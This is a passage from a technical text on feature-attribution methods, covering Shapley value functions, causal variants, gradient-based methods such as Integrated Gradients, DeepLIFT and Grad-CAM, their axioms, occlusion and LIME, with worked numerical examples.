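In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question whether Shapley values provide a contrastive explanation. With the usual baseline, Shapley values explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. There may be no possible input with the average output, so it can be a foil that nobody expected. Merrick and Taly's proposal to use a reference group of real cases removes this objection.

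Their second doubt, which is harder to answer, is that a Shapley value combines many contrasts when the person asked for one. It is an average over many hypothetical inputs, each a mixture of the explained case and the reference. In the lender's formula this makes no difference, because each percentage point of debt subtracts 3 points whatever the other features are. But in a model whose features interact, the effect of changing only the applicant's debt is just one of the effects in the average. The applicant therefore can't learn from the Shapley value what would happen after paying off the debt, even when the baseline is a person who got the loan.

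Kumar and colleagues show that a Shapley value can mislead even when a model has only one feature. Suppose a model computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. For a person with x = 1, the output is 2 and the Shapley value of x is +2. This person might conclude that raising x further would raise the score, but the score is already at its maximum.

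Kumar and colleagues also use Lipton's example of a beetle species to argue that Shapley values conflict with the way people select causes. The beetles grow long wings if they live at certain temperatures and carry either of two mutations. Lipton holds that temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because the wings would have been normal at another temperature, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value splits the credit among all three.

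For a beetle with both mutations, the split of credit depends on the baseline. If the baseline beetle has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, temperature gets two-thirds of the credit and each mutation gets one-sixth, which at least matches Lipton's order of preference. If the baseline beetle has the same mutations and lives at another temperature, temperature gets all the credit. A good foil can therefore produce the selective answer, but only if the practitioner already knows which causes to hold fixed.

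### Correlated features

To compute Shapley values, the practitioner needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in a set S count as present. Write x_S for the explained input's values of those features and S̄ for the absent features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common definitions:

- **Single reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_S̄). The absent features take their values from one baseline input x′.
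- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]. The absent features take values from many reference inputs, and v(S) is the average output.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output over only those inputs that share the explained input's values for the features in S.

If an income of 40,000 is the only feature present, the marginal value function fills in debts from all applicants, while the conditional one fills in debts only from applicants who earn 40,000. The two functions agree when the features are independent but can give quite different scores when the features are correlated.

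Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a model that recommends every man and no woman who applies to a removals company. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, compared with an average of 0.9. With the marginal value function, being male contributes 0.10 to this difference and lifting well contributes nothing. With the conditional one, each contributes 0.05. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. An auditor who saw the conditional scores might believe that the model gives lifting ability as much weight as sex, although it ignores lifting ability.

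Kumar and colleagues describe how the same behaviour can be useful to a different auditor. A lender that excludes a sensitive feature may still use a stand-in for it, such as the applicant's neighbourhood in redlining. The conditional value function can give the excluded feature a score, which reveals the connection. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values gave some credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Such a score shows that a feature carries information about the output, but not that the model uses the feature.

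Conditional scores also depend on which columns the practitioner includes. Kumar and colleagues imagine a data set with features A and B, plus an added column C that always equals B. Suppose the model computes A × B, each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and every feature of the explained input is 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.

| Columns in the explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
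| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The copy adds no information, yet A's share rises from a half to two-thirds, and B and C together get less than B had alone. This happens because A and B produce the output only jointly. Across the possible orders of adding features, B's value is now more often known, from either B or C, before A is added, so A more often gets the credit for completing the pair. If B is a sensitive feature and C an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different figures just because they list different columns.

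Marginal scores have a different weakness when columns duplicate each other. If column C duplicates column B, C correctly gets 0 for the model A × B. A model that computes A × C gives the same output for every real input, but its marginal scores credit C and not B. The scores depend on how the model would behave if B and C differed, which never happens in real inputs.

### Off-distribution inputs

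An input in which B and C differ is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on. Marginal and single-reference value functions create such inputs whenever they combine incompatible values from two cases. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Filling in the third from another case almost always breaks this rule. A lender's records might contain an income of 40,000, a debt of 20,000 and a debt percentage of 50. If the debt percentage is treated as absent, the marginal value function may replace it with 30, which is impossible given the income and debt.

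A linear formula gives a sensible answer even for an impossible applicant, because each feature adds its points separately. A more flexible model has had no training on impossible applicants, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and the attribution averages these outputs with the others. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to output "dog" when many random pixels are black. If pixels are made absent by blacking them out, an explanation of a dog picture will partly describe the effect of black pixels on the classifier. A developer can also exploit this problem. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against people on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

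The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs, but it is difficult to compute. With d features there are 2^d sets S, and each needs its own estimate of how the absent features vary given the present ones. Chen and colleagues made the calculation manageable for linear models by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) offers two more general techniques, one that learns to fill in absent features realistically and one that learns v(S) directly. Both require training an additional model, whose errors can affect the scores. Merrick and Taly also show that the conditional value function does not fit their scheme of averaging over comparisons with individual references. It therefore has no reference group in their sense, and the practitioner cannot turn it into a comparison with, say, the applicants who were barely approved.

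Kumar and colleagues call the choice of comparison a catch-22. In practice, the choice depends on what the explanation is for, especially which causes it is supposed to identify.

### What causes the output and what causes the outcome

Asking why a model predicted that a person would default is different from asking why that person would default. To answer the first question, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. In the real world, age, income and debt affect one another in ways that may be unknown. In the program, the inputs cause the output but not each other, so typing a different income into the form leaves the debt field unchanged.

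This leads directly to the marginal value function. Causal theory, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, writes do(X = x) for setting a variable to a value from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value. Setting some inputs leaves the others distributed as they were, so

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

and no knowledge of the outside world is needed. Lundberg and Lee had defined their Shapley values with the conditional value function and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right all along and that attempts to "improve" it by estimating the conditional version more accurately were a mistake. In their view, an input that someone could change without ever affecting the output should get a score of zero.

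Chen and colleagues accept this argument for a lender but not in general. They trained a model to predict default from Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, and replaced the top features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly how much the output would change if the feature took its average value, which is what the test measured. The experiment still shows how much an applicant could lose by following the conditional ranking, which can lead them to change features that the model barely uses.

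In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that uses as few genes as possible. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, including genes that affect the response. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. A biologist looking for genes to test doesn't particularly care which one the model picked. Chen and colleagues describe the marginal scores as true to the model and the conditional ones as true to the data.

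An attribution that is true to the data can still fail to identify causes. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 fits either a diabetic who ate nothing or a healthy person who ate 100 grams. Once the reading is known, learning that the patient ate a large breakfast should therefore lower the estimated chance of diabetes. Conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score for this reason, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

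The score correctly describes how the evidence fits together and is wrong only as a claim about what causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose calculating each feature's relevance while setting the other features from outside instead of observing them. Once the glucose level is set artificially, it no longer contains any information about breakfast or diabetes, and the score for carbohydrates falls to zero. This method requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which a table of measurements does not generally show.

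### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, ask a question that lies between the two. They explain the model's output, as Janzing and colleagues do, but they take into account how the features affect one another in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here do(·) refers to changing the person's real income, not just the number on the form. In the invented lender example, typing an income of 50,000 instead of 40,000 raises the applicant's score from 240 to 280. But if the applicant got a pay rise to 50,000 and still owed 20,000, debt would also fall from 50% to 40% of income, and the score would reach 310. Income therefore has a direct effect of 40 points and an indirect effect, through debt, of 30, and the marginal value function includes only direct effects.

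Heskes and colleagues also appeal to norm theory. A temperature of 13°C is cool for October and mild for December in Washington. Suppose a model predicts 100 more bike rentals for each extra degree and doesn't use the season at all. Suppose also that 13°C is 3 degrees below the yearly average, and that a normal October day is 2 degrees above that average and a normal December day 10 degrees below it. Their formulas then give these contributions:

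| Method | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Causal | +100 | −400 | −500 | +200 |
| Asymmetric causal | +200 | −500 | −1,000 | +700 |

Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values on real data, for two days in October and December 2012 with almost the same temperature and predicted rentals. The marginal scores are the same on both days. The causal scores show that the December day was warm for the time of year, which is closer to what a person would probably say. The asymmetric version always adds causes before their effects, so the season gets full credit for its influence on temperature. Heskes and colleagues think this version may suit chains of events in time, for which some psychologists hold that people mainly credit the root cause. They left it to user studies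 to test whether people find causal Shapley values more helpful.

The direction of causation also matters. If the model had predicted hotel bookings from the season alone, conditional Shapley values would have given temperature part of the credit, because temperature is evidence about the season. Causal Shapley values would have given it none, because changing the temperature does not change the season.

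Another variant explains the real outcome instead of the model's output. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) contrasts causal Shapley values with do-Shapley values, which use v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The paper's own method scores each causal link between features, then adds up the scores of the links that lead out of each feature.

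### Estimating causal attributions

Until recently, do-Shapley values were impractical for all but small problems. With d features, each of the 2^d sets of features needed its own formula for estimating an intervention's effect from observational data, and its own trained models to evaluate that formula. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) replaces all of these with one model of the data, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. The trained model can simulate any intervention by fixing the chosen variables and computing the rest with their functions. The simulation gives the correct answer if the causal graph is right, the model fits the data, and the data are in principle enough to determine the effect.

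Their salary example compares this with the older value functions. Age affects education, both affect seniority, and only education and seniority directly affect the chance of a high salary. For an older, educated and senior employee, that chance is 0.90, compared with an average of 0.39. Their equations give the following contributions:

| Value function | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
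| Marginal | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| do-Shapley | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The marginal scores give age no credit because it is not in the salary formula, which is the right answer for someone checking the formula for age discrimination. The conditional scores give age credit, but they also treat a degree as if it could make a person older, because educated employees in the data are older on average. The do-Shapley scores count only effects that run from cause to consequence. They give seniority the least credit because much of it results from age and education.

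Parafita and colleagues also found a way to skip redundant simulations. If one feature affects the outcome only through another, fixing the first makes no difference once the second is fixed. In random graphs where this often happened, the shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster than simulating every set of fixed features each time it came up. It helped much less with 100 features, where explaining one case with 1,000 random orderings of the features took 21 minutes instead of 26.

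The causal graph, which the method takes as given, is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Parafita and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to mistakes in the graph. They drew the one for their diabetes demonstration by common sense, and they ask readers not to treat the conclusions as medical findings. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph from the data using the PC algorithm, a standard procedure. As Martin and Haufe note, observations alone do not in general determine what causes what, so someone who knows the subject still needs to check a graph learned this way.

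Heskes and colleagues require less of the practitioner, who sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and says whether correlations within each group come from a shared cause or from the features affecting one another. For the bike rentals, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. They attributed the correlation between their two season variables to a shared cause, and the correlations among the weather variables to those variables affecting one another. A lender could probably say with some confidence that age comes before income, but might struggle to say whether debt causes missed payments or the reverse.

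## Computing attributions from gradients and internal signals

Once a practitioner has chosen a target output and a baseline, a program computes the scores. It can remove features and run the model again, which works for any model but is slow when there are many features. Removing each pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph in turn takes about 50,000 runs. A program with access to a neural network's internals can instead get a number for every pixel from one backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks. The backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers to find how strongly the output depends on each earlier value.

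### The gradient and gradient times input

A feature's gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output with respect to that feature, or how fast the output changes as the feature changes slightly. A saliency map is a picture of the gradient's absolute value at every pixel. It shows where small changes would matter most, but not in which direction. Gradient times input multiplies the signed slope by the feature's value:

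φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient and gradient times input measure different things, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the predicted $115,000 comes from the first. A refused applicant might likewise want to know which feature to change or which one produced the score, and these may be different features.

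In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, but in other models the slope at the input can be a poor guide to how the output got there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output depends on a single feature x, rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then staying flat. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0, the feature accounts for the whole change in output. Yet its gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. This problem, called saturation, would also arise if a lender awarded points for income only up to a cap. For an applicant above the cap, a gradient of 0 correctly implies that a pay rise would not help, but it would be wrong to conclude that income had nothing to do with the score.

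Gradient times input can also overcount. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each slope is 1, so each feature gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is 1.

### Averaging over noise

The gradient of a deep network can change sharply between two nearly identical pictures, which makes saliency maps look speckled. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

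φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ), where εₖ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Sarpong and Commey show that this average estimates the exact gradient of a version of the model blurred by the noise. More noise makes the map steadier but moves the blurred model further from the model being explained. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, and the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the example above, only noisy copies that fall below x = 1 have a slope of 1, so the score is about 0.02 with a noise level σ of 0.5 and about 0.16 with σ = 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's maps as slightly less precise locally but much clearer. Greater clarity makes a map more plausible, but it isn't evidence that the map is faithful.

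### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the use of a baseline by how people assign blame, which they describe as comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The method moves all the features together in a straight line and multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance it travelled:

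IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

The product f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows how the scores depend on the baseline. On the path from (0, 0), both features equal α at every point. The slope for each feature is the current value of the other, which averages ½, so the scores are (½, ½). They explain why the output is 1 rather than what it would be with neither feature. On the path from (1, 0), x₁ stays at 1 and gets a score of 0, while the slope for x₂ is 1 throughout, so the scores are (0, 1). These scores explain why the output is 1 rather than what it would be with x₁ alone. The zero for x₁ again fits Lipton's difference condition.

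Such a zero can mislead when the practitioner did not choose the baseline as a foil. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that with an all-black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph scores 0. If the photograph shows a blackbird, those pixels may be what the network recognised.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness when the gradient exists along the path. Let h(α) be the output at point α on the path. By the chain rule, h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

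A program approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m evenly spaced points, which takes m backward passes. In the saturation example, five points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the output, and using more points if they don't. This check can detect a numerical error but not an unsuitable baseline.

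### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT avoid the repeated passes. Both work backward from the output to the input, dividing a quantity among the units of each layer in turn. LRP divides the output itself, while DeepLIFT divides the difference between that output and the baseline's, so it also needs one run of the model on the baseline.

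LRP comes with several sharing rules. The ε-rule divides the amount Rⱼ held by unit j according to how much each earlier unit i fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ)] Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, and bⱼ is a constant that unit j adds. The rule is named after ε, a tiny number that the program adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

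DeepLIFT works like an ordinary backward pass, except that it replaces the slope of each unit by the unit's average slope between the baseline and the input. If a unit turns z into g(z), and z′ is the value it receives for the baseline, the standard "Rescale" rule uses

[g(z) − g(z′)] / (z − z′)

An example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how the methods differ. Suppose a lender limits a borrower's monthly repayment to income minus rent minus 1, in thousands, and never lets the limit fall below zero. With an income of 3 and a rent of 1, the limit is 1. The baseline is a person with no income and no rent, whose limit is 0. Two small networks could compute this rule:

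- **Network A:** max(0, income − rent − 1)
- **Network B:** max(0, max(0, income − 1) − rent)

They give the same limit to every borrower, but not always the same explanation.

| Method | Network A: income, rent | Network B: income, rent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

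Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 because the limit stays at zero for the first half of the path, until income covers the other costs. In network A, DeepLIFT reaches the same scores in one step by using the unit's average slope, which is ½ because its output goes from 0 to 1 while its value goes from −1 to 1. In network B, the inner unit has an average slope of ⅔ and the outer unit a slope of 1, so income gets 3 × ⅔ = 2. A borrower has no reason to care in which order the lender subtracts the costs, so the difference between the two networks' scores is a defect in the explanation.

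The LRP scores add up to 2, not 1, because the ε-rule assigns the remaining −1 to the constant. A version of LRP that assigns nothing to constants produces the same scores as DeepLIFT here, so its scores also differ between the two networks.

Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP's ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which compute max(0, z). This is why the two methods match in the table, and why LRP with this rule gives 0 in the saturation example, while DeepLIFT gives 1. The ε-rule fails with some other units because it relies on the ratio of a unit's output to its input. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is near 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is only about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores for networks of such units were concentrated on a few features.

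In the same tests, DeepLIFT's scores were usually very close to those of Integrated Gradients. They differed on a text model that multiplies internal signals together, where DeepLIFT no longer satisfies completeness. Sarpong and Commey warn against assuming that the two methods agree on networks with attention, the central mechanism of current language models.

Other sharing rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) propose one for DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It is meant to find dependencies that other methods miss when opposing contributions cancel out. Anyone who reports LRP or DeepLIFT scores therefore has to name the rule as well as the method.

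### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers that use convolutional layers, which scan a picture for visual patterns. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map Aᵏ records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM computes the slope of a class's logit at every position, averages the slopes over each map to get a weight αₖ, and adds up the weighted maps:

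L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The program then enlarges L to the size of the photograph. The result shows roughly which regions, rather than which single pixels, contain evidence for a class. It does not divide the output among those regions, and the max discards all evidence against the class. As with the gradient norm, a practitioner with a contrastive question has to subtract one class's logit from the other's before computing the map.

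Averaging the slopes can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. Suppose one pattern appears with strength 1 at two positions, and the slopes there are +2 and −1. The weight is the average, ½, so Grad-CAM highlights both positions equally, although the pattern at the second position lowers the class's score. The variant HiResCAM multiplies the strength at each position by the slope there, which gives +2 and −1.

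### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no experiment they could think of would separate a badly behaved explanation from a badly behaved model. They therefore argued from axioms, properties that any good attribution should have:

- **Sensitivity:** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.
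- **Implementation invariance:** Two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Completeness:** The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Linearity:** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

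Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these axioms wherever it can be computed. It cannot be computed, for example, for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), because the function's partial derivatives do not exist along the straight path between those points. Each of the other methods breaks at least one axiom.

| Method | Access and cost | Question its number answers | Axioms it can break |
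|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients; 1 backward pass | What would a tiny change in this feature do? | Sensitivity, completeness |
| Gradient times input | Gradients; 1 pass | What would the feature contribute if the present slope held all the way from zero? | Sensitivity, completeness |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients; n passes | What would a tiny change do, on average, for inputs near this one? | Sensitivity, completeness |
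| Integrated Gradients | Gradients; usually 20 to 300 passes | How much of the change from the baseline came from this feature, if all features moved together? | None, where the slopes exist |
| LRP | Every layer; 1 pass | How much of the output reaches this feature under the chosen sharing rule? | Depends on the rule: sensitivity, dummy, completeness, implementation invariance |
| DeepLIFT | Every layer; 1 pass and a run on the baseline | How much of the change from the baseline reaches this feature under the rule? | Implementation invariance; completeness if the network multiplies signals |
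| Grad-CAM | One convolutional layer; 1 partial pass | Which regions contain patterns that raise this class's score? | Sensitivity, completeness, linearity, implementation invariance |

Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, but networks A and B are a counterexample.

### Whether the axioms leave only one method

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies the axioms. They used a theorem from economics about how the users of a joint project should share its cost to conclude that any method satisfying dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness must add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input. They then argued that only the straight path also satisfies symmetry.

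Both parts of the argument have gaps. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, and without those assumptions even a path that overshoots the input and doubles back satisfies the axioms. They repair the argument by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature gets a negative score if moving the features towards the input never lowers the output. This still allows every path that doesn't double back and averages of such paths, including the Shapley value, which averages over all the paths that switch one feature at a time.

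Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the claim about the straight path. The symmetry axiom applies only to features whose values equal each other in both the input and the baseline, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others without violating the axiom. They still consider the straight path the simplest choice and would not abandon it without a justification.

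Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove four results that do single out Integrated Gradients. Each needs further assumptions:

1. The method follows one path that never doubles back, satisfies symmetry, and gives the same scores if a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
2. It satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, the rule about units, and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, and requires scores in proportion to the features' values.
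3. It satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Under this last axiom, if one feature's slope is everywhere at least as high as another's, its score per unit of change must be at least as high too. For networks with ReLUs, the proof also needs non-decreasing positivity or a modified monotonicity axiom.
4. It divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents and extends this to other smooth functions through their Taylor series, which build a function out of such products.

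Someone who rejects these assumptions has no reason to accept the conclusion. For example, let f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split fairer, since x₁ enters the product 100 times. But setting either feature to zero would make the output zero, which is a reason to treat the features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that a proportional split seems more natural for dividing a return among investors than for explaining a model, and they doubt that any single method is best.

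Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a case that bears more directly on selectivity, the function f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Naming only x₁ is more selective, and it would be the natural answer to why the output is not higher than 1. But with a baseline of (0, 0), the question is why the output is higher than 0, and that required both features to rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. The axioms constrain how a method divides the credit, but they don't address which causes a person would mention.

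### When to use a gradient method

Gradient methods are a reasonable choice for a neural network that has thousands of input features and whose weights the practitioner can access. They don't work for a model available only through a web service that returns just its outputs, or for models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and so have a slope of zero almost everywhere. For a loan model with six columns, removing features takes so little computation that there is little need for gradients.

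The plain gradient shows how a small change in the input would affect the output. Integrated Gradients is the best default among these methods for explaining why the output differs from that of a meaningful baseline. Anyone can check that its scores add up to this difference, and the scores are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT needs less computation and can be used instead where a test on some examples shows that the two agree. Grad-CAM is enough to find out whether an image classifier relied on the animal or the background, though a developer should first run the sanity checks that have shown some saliency methods to be insensitive to the model.

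Removing features one at a time may work better for a reader who wants only one or two reasons. Ancona and colleagues found that this method was better at identifying the few most important features, while Integrated Gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many. In one test on a handwritten zero, deleting pixels in the order ranked by single removal changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. They also proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the gradient methods they studied can produce scores that correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features.

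Scores for single pixels deserve particular caution. Ancona and colleagues found that, on the large image classifier Inception V3, gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness or an applicant with one and a half missed payments. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) is designed to reduce the resulting noise by letting the path depend on the model's gradients, but this gives up the simplicity of a straight line.

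Sundararajan and colleagues report their clearest successes from developers looking for faults. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat atoms as interchangeable if they were of the same type and had the same number of each kind of bond.

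## Computing attributions by removing features

Where gradient methods don't work, a practitioner can still remove features, rerun the model and see how the output changes. Removal methods differ in which features they remove together and in how they turn the changes into scores.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion removes one feature, keeps the others and records how far the output falls. Let N be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the value function, the output when only the features in S count as present. The score is

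φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

With a single baseline input, this takes one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. The score is easy to understand because people often think about a cause by asking whether things would have turned out differently without it.

Occlusion can give misleading attributions when features work together or substitute for each other. Suppose a lender adds 60 points to the score of an applicant who can offer security. A strict rule requires both a guarantor and a house, while a lenient rule requires only one of them. One applicant has both, and the baseline is a person with neither. Under the strict rule, occlusion attributes 60 points to each feature, because removing either one loses all 60, so the attributions add up to twice the real difference. Under the lenient rule, it attributes 0 to each, because the applicant keeps the points when either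 one is removed. Someone reading those zeros would wrongly conclude that security didn't affect the score.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) also describes the reverse procedure, which adds a single feature to the baseline. This produces the opposite errors, giving each feature 0 under the strict rule and 60 under the lenient one. Measuring what the features do together requires removing them in combination.

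### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removed features in random combinations and fitted a simple model to the results. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), has five steps for a text or a photograph:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each of which keeps a random selection of the parts. In a photograph, grey out the missing patches.
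3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The practitioner sets σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose K parts using the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Then fit an additive model g to the outputs, using only those parts.

The fit minimises Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² over the copies, and the coefficients of g are the scores. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from the image classifier Inception took about ten minutes.

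LIME is selective by design because a practitioner can limit an explanation to K features, such as three. A short list was enough to expose a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

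The choice of σ can change the attributions, and no value is obviously right. In the security example, suppose LIME uses each of the four possible copies once, and each removal multiplies a copy's weight by w. Solving the regression gives each feature 60/(1 + w) points under the strict rule and 60w/(1 + w) under the lenient rule. When w is close to 0, only the nearest copies count and LIME gives the same attributions as occlusion. When w is 1, all the copies count equally and each feature gets 30 points under either rule. Under the strict rule, g then has a constant of −15, so it gives the applicant 45 points instead of the 60 it is supposed to explain.

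Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that an additive model may fit badly when the original model is far from linear near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies of the input and reporting it. This check would not detect a poor choice of parts. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches can explain the label.

### The Shapley value

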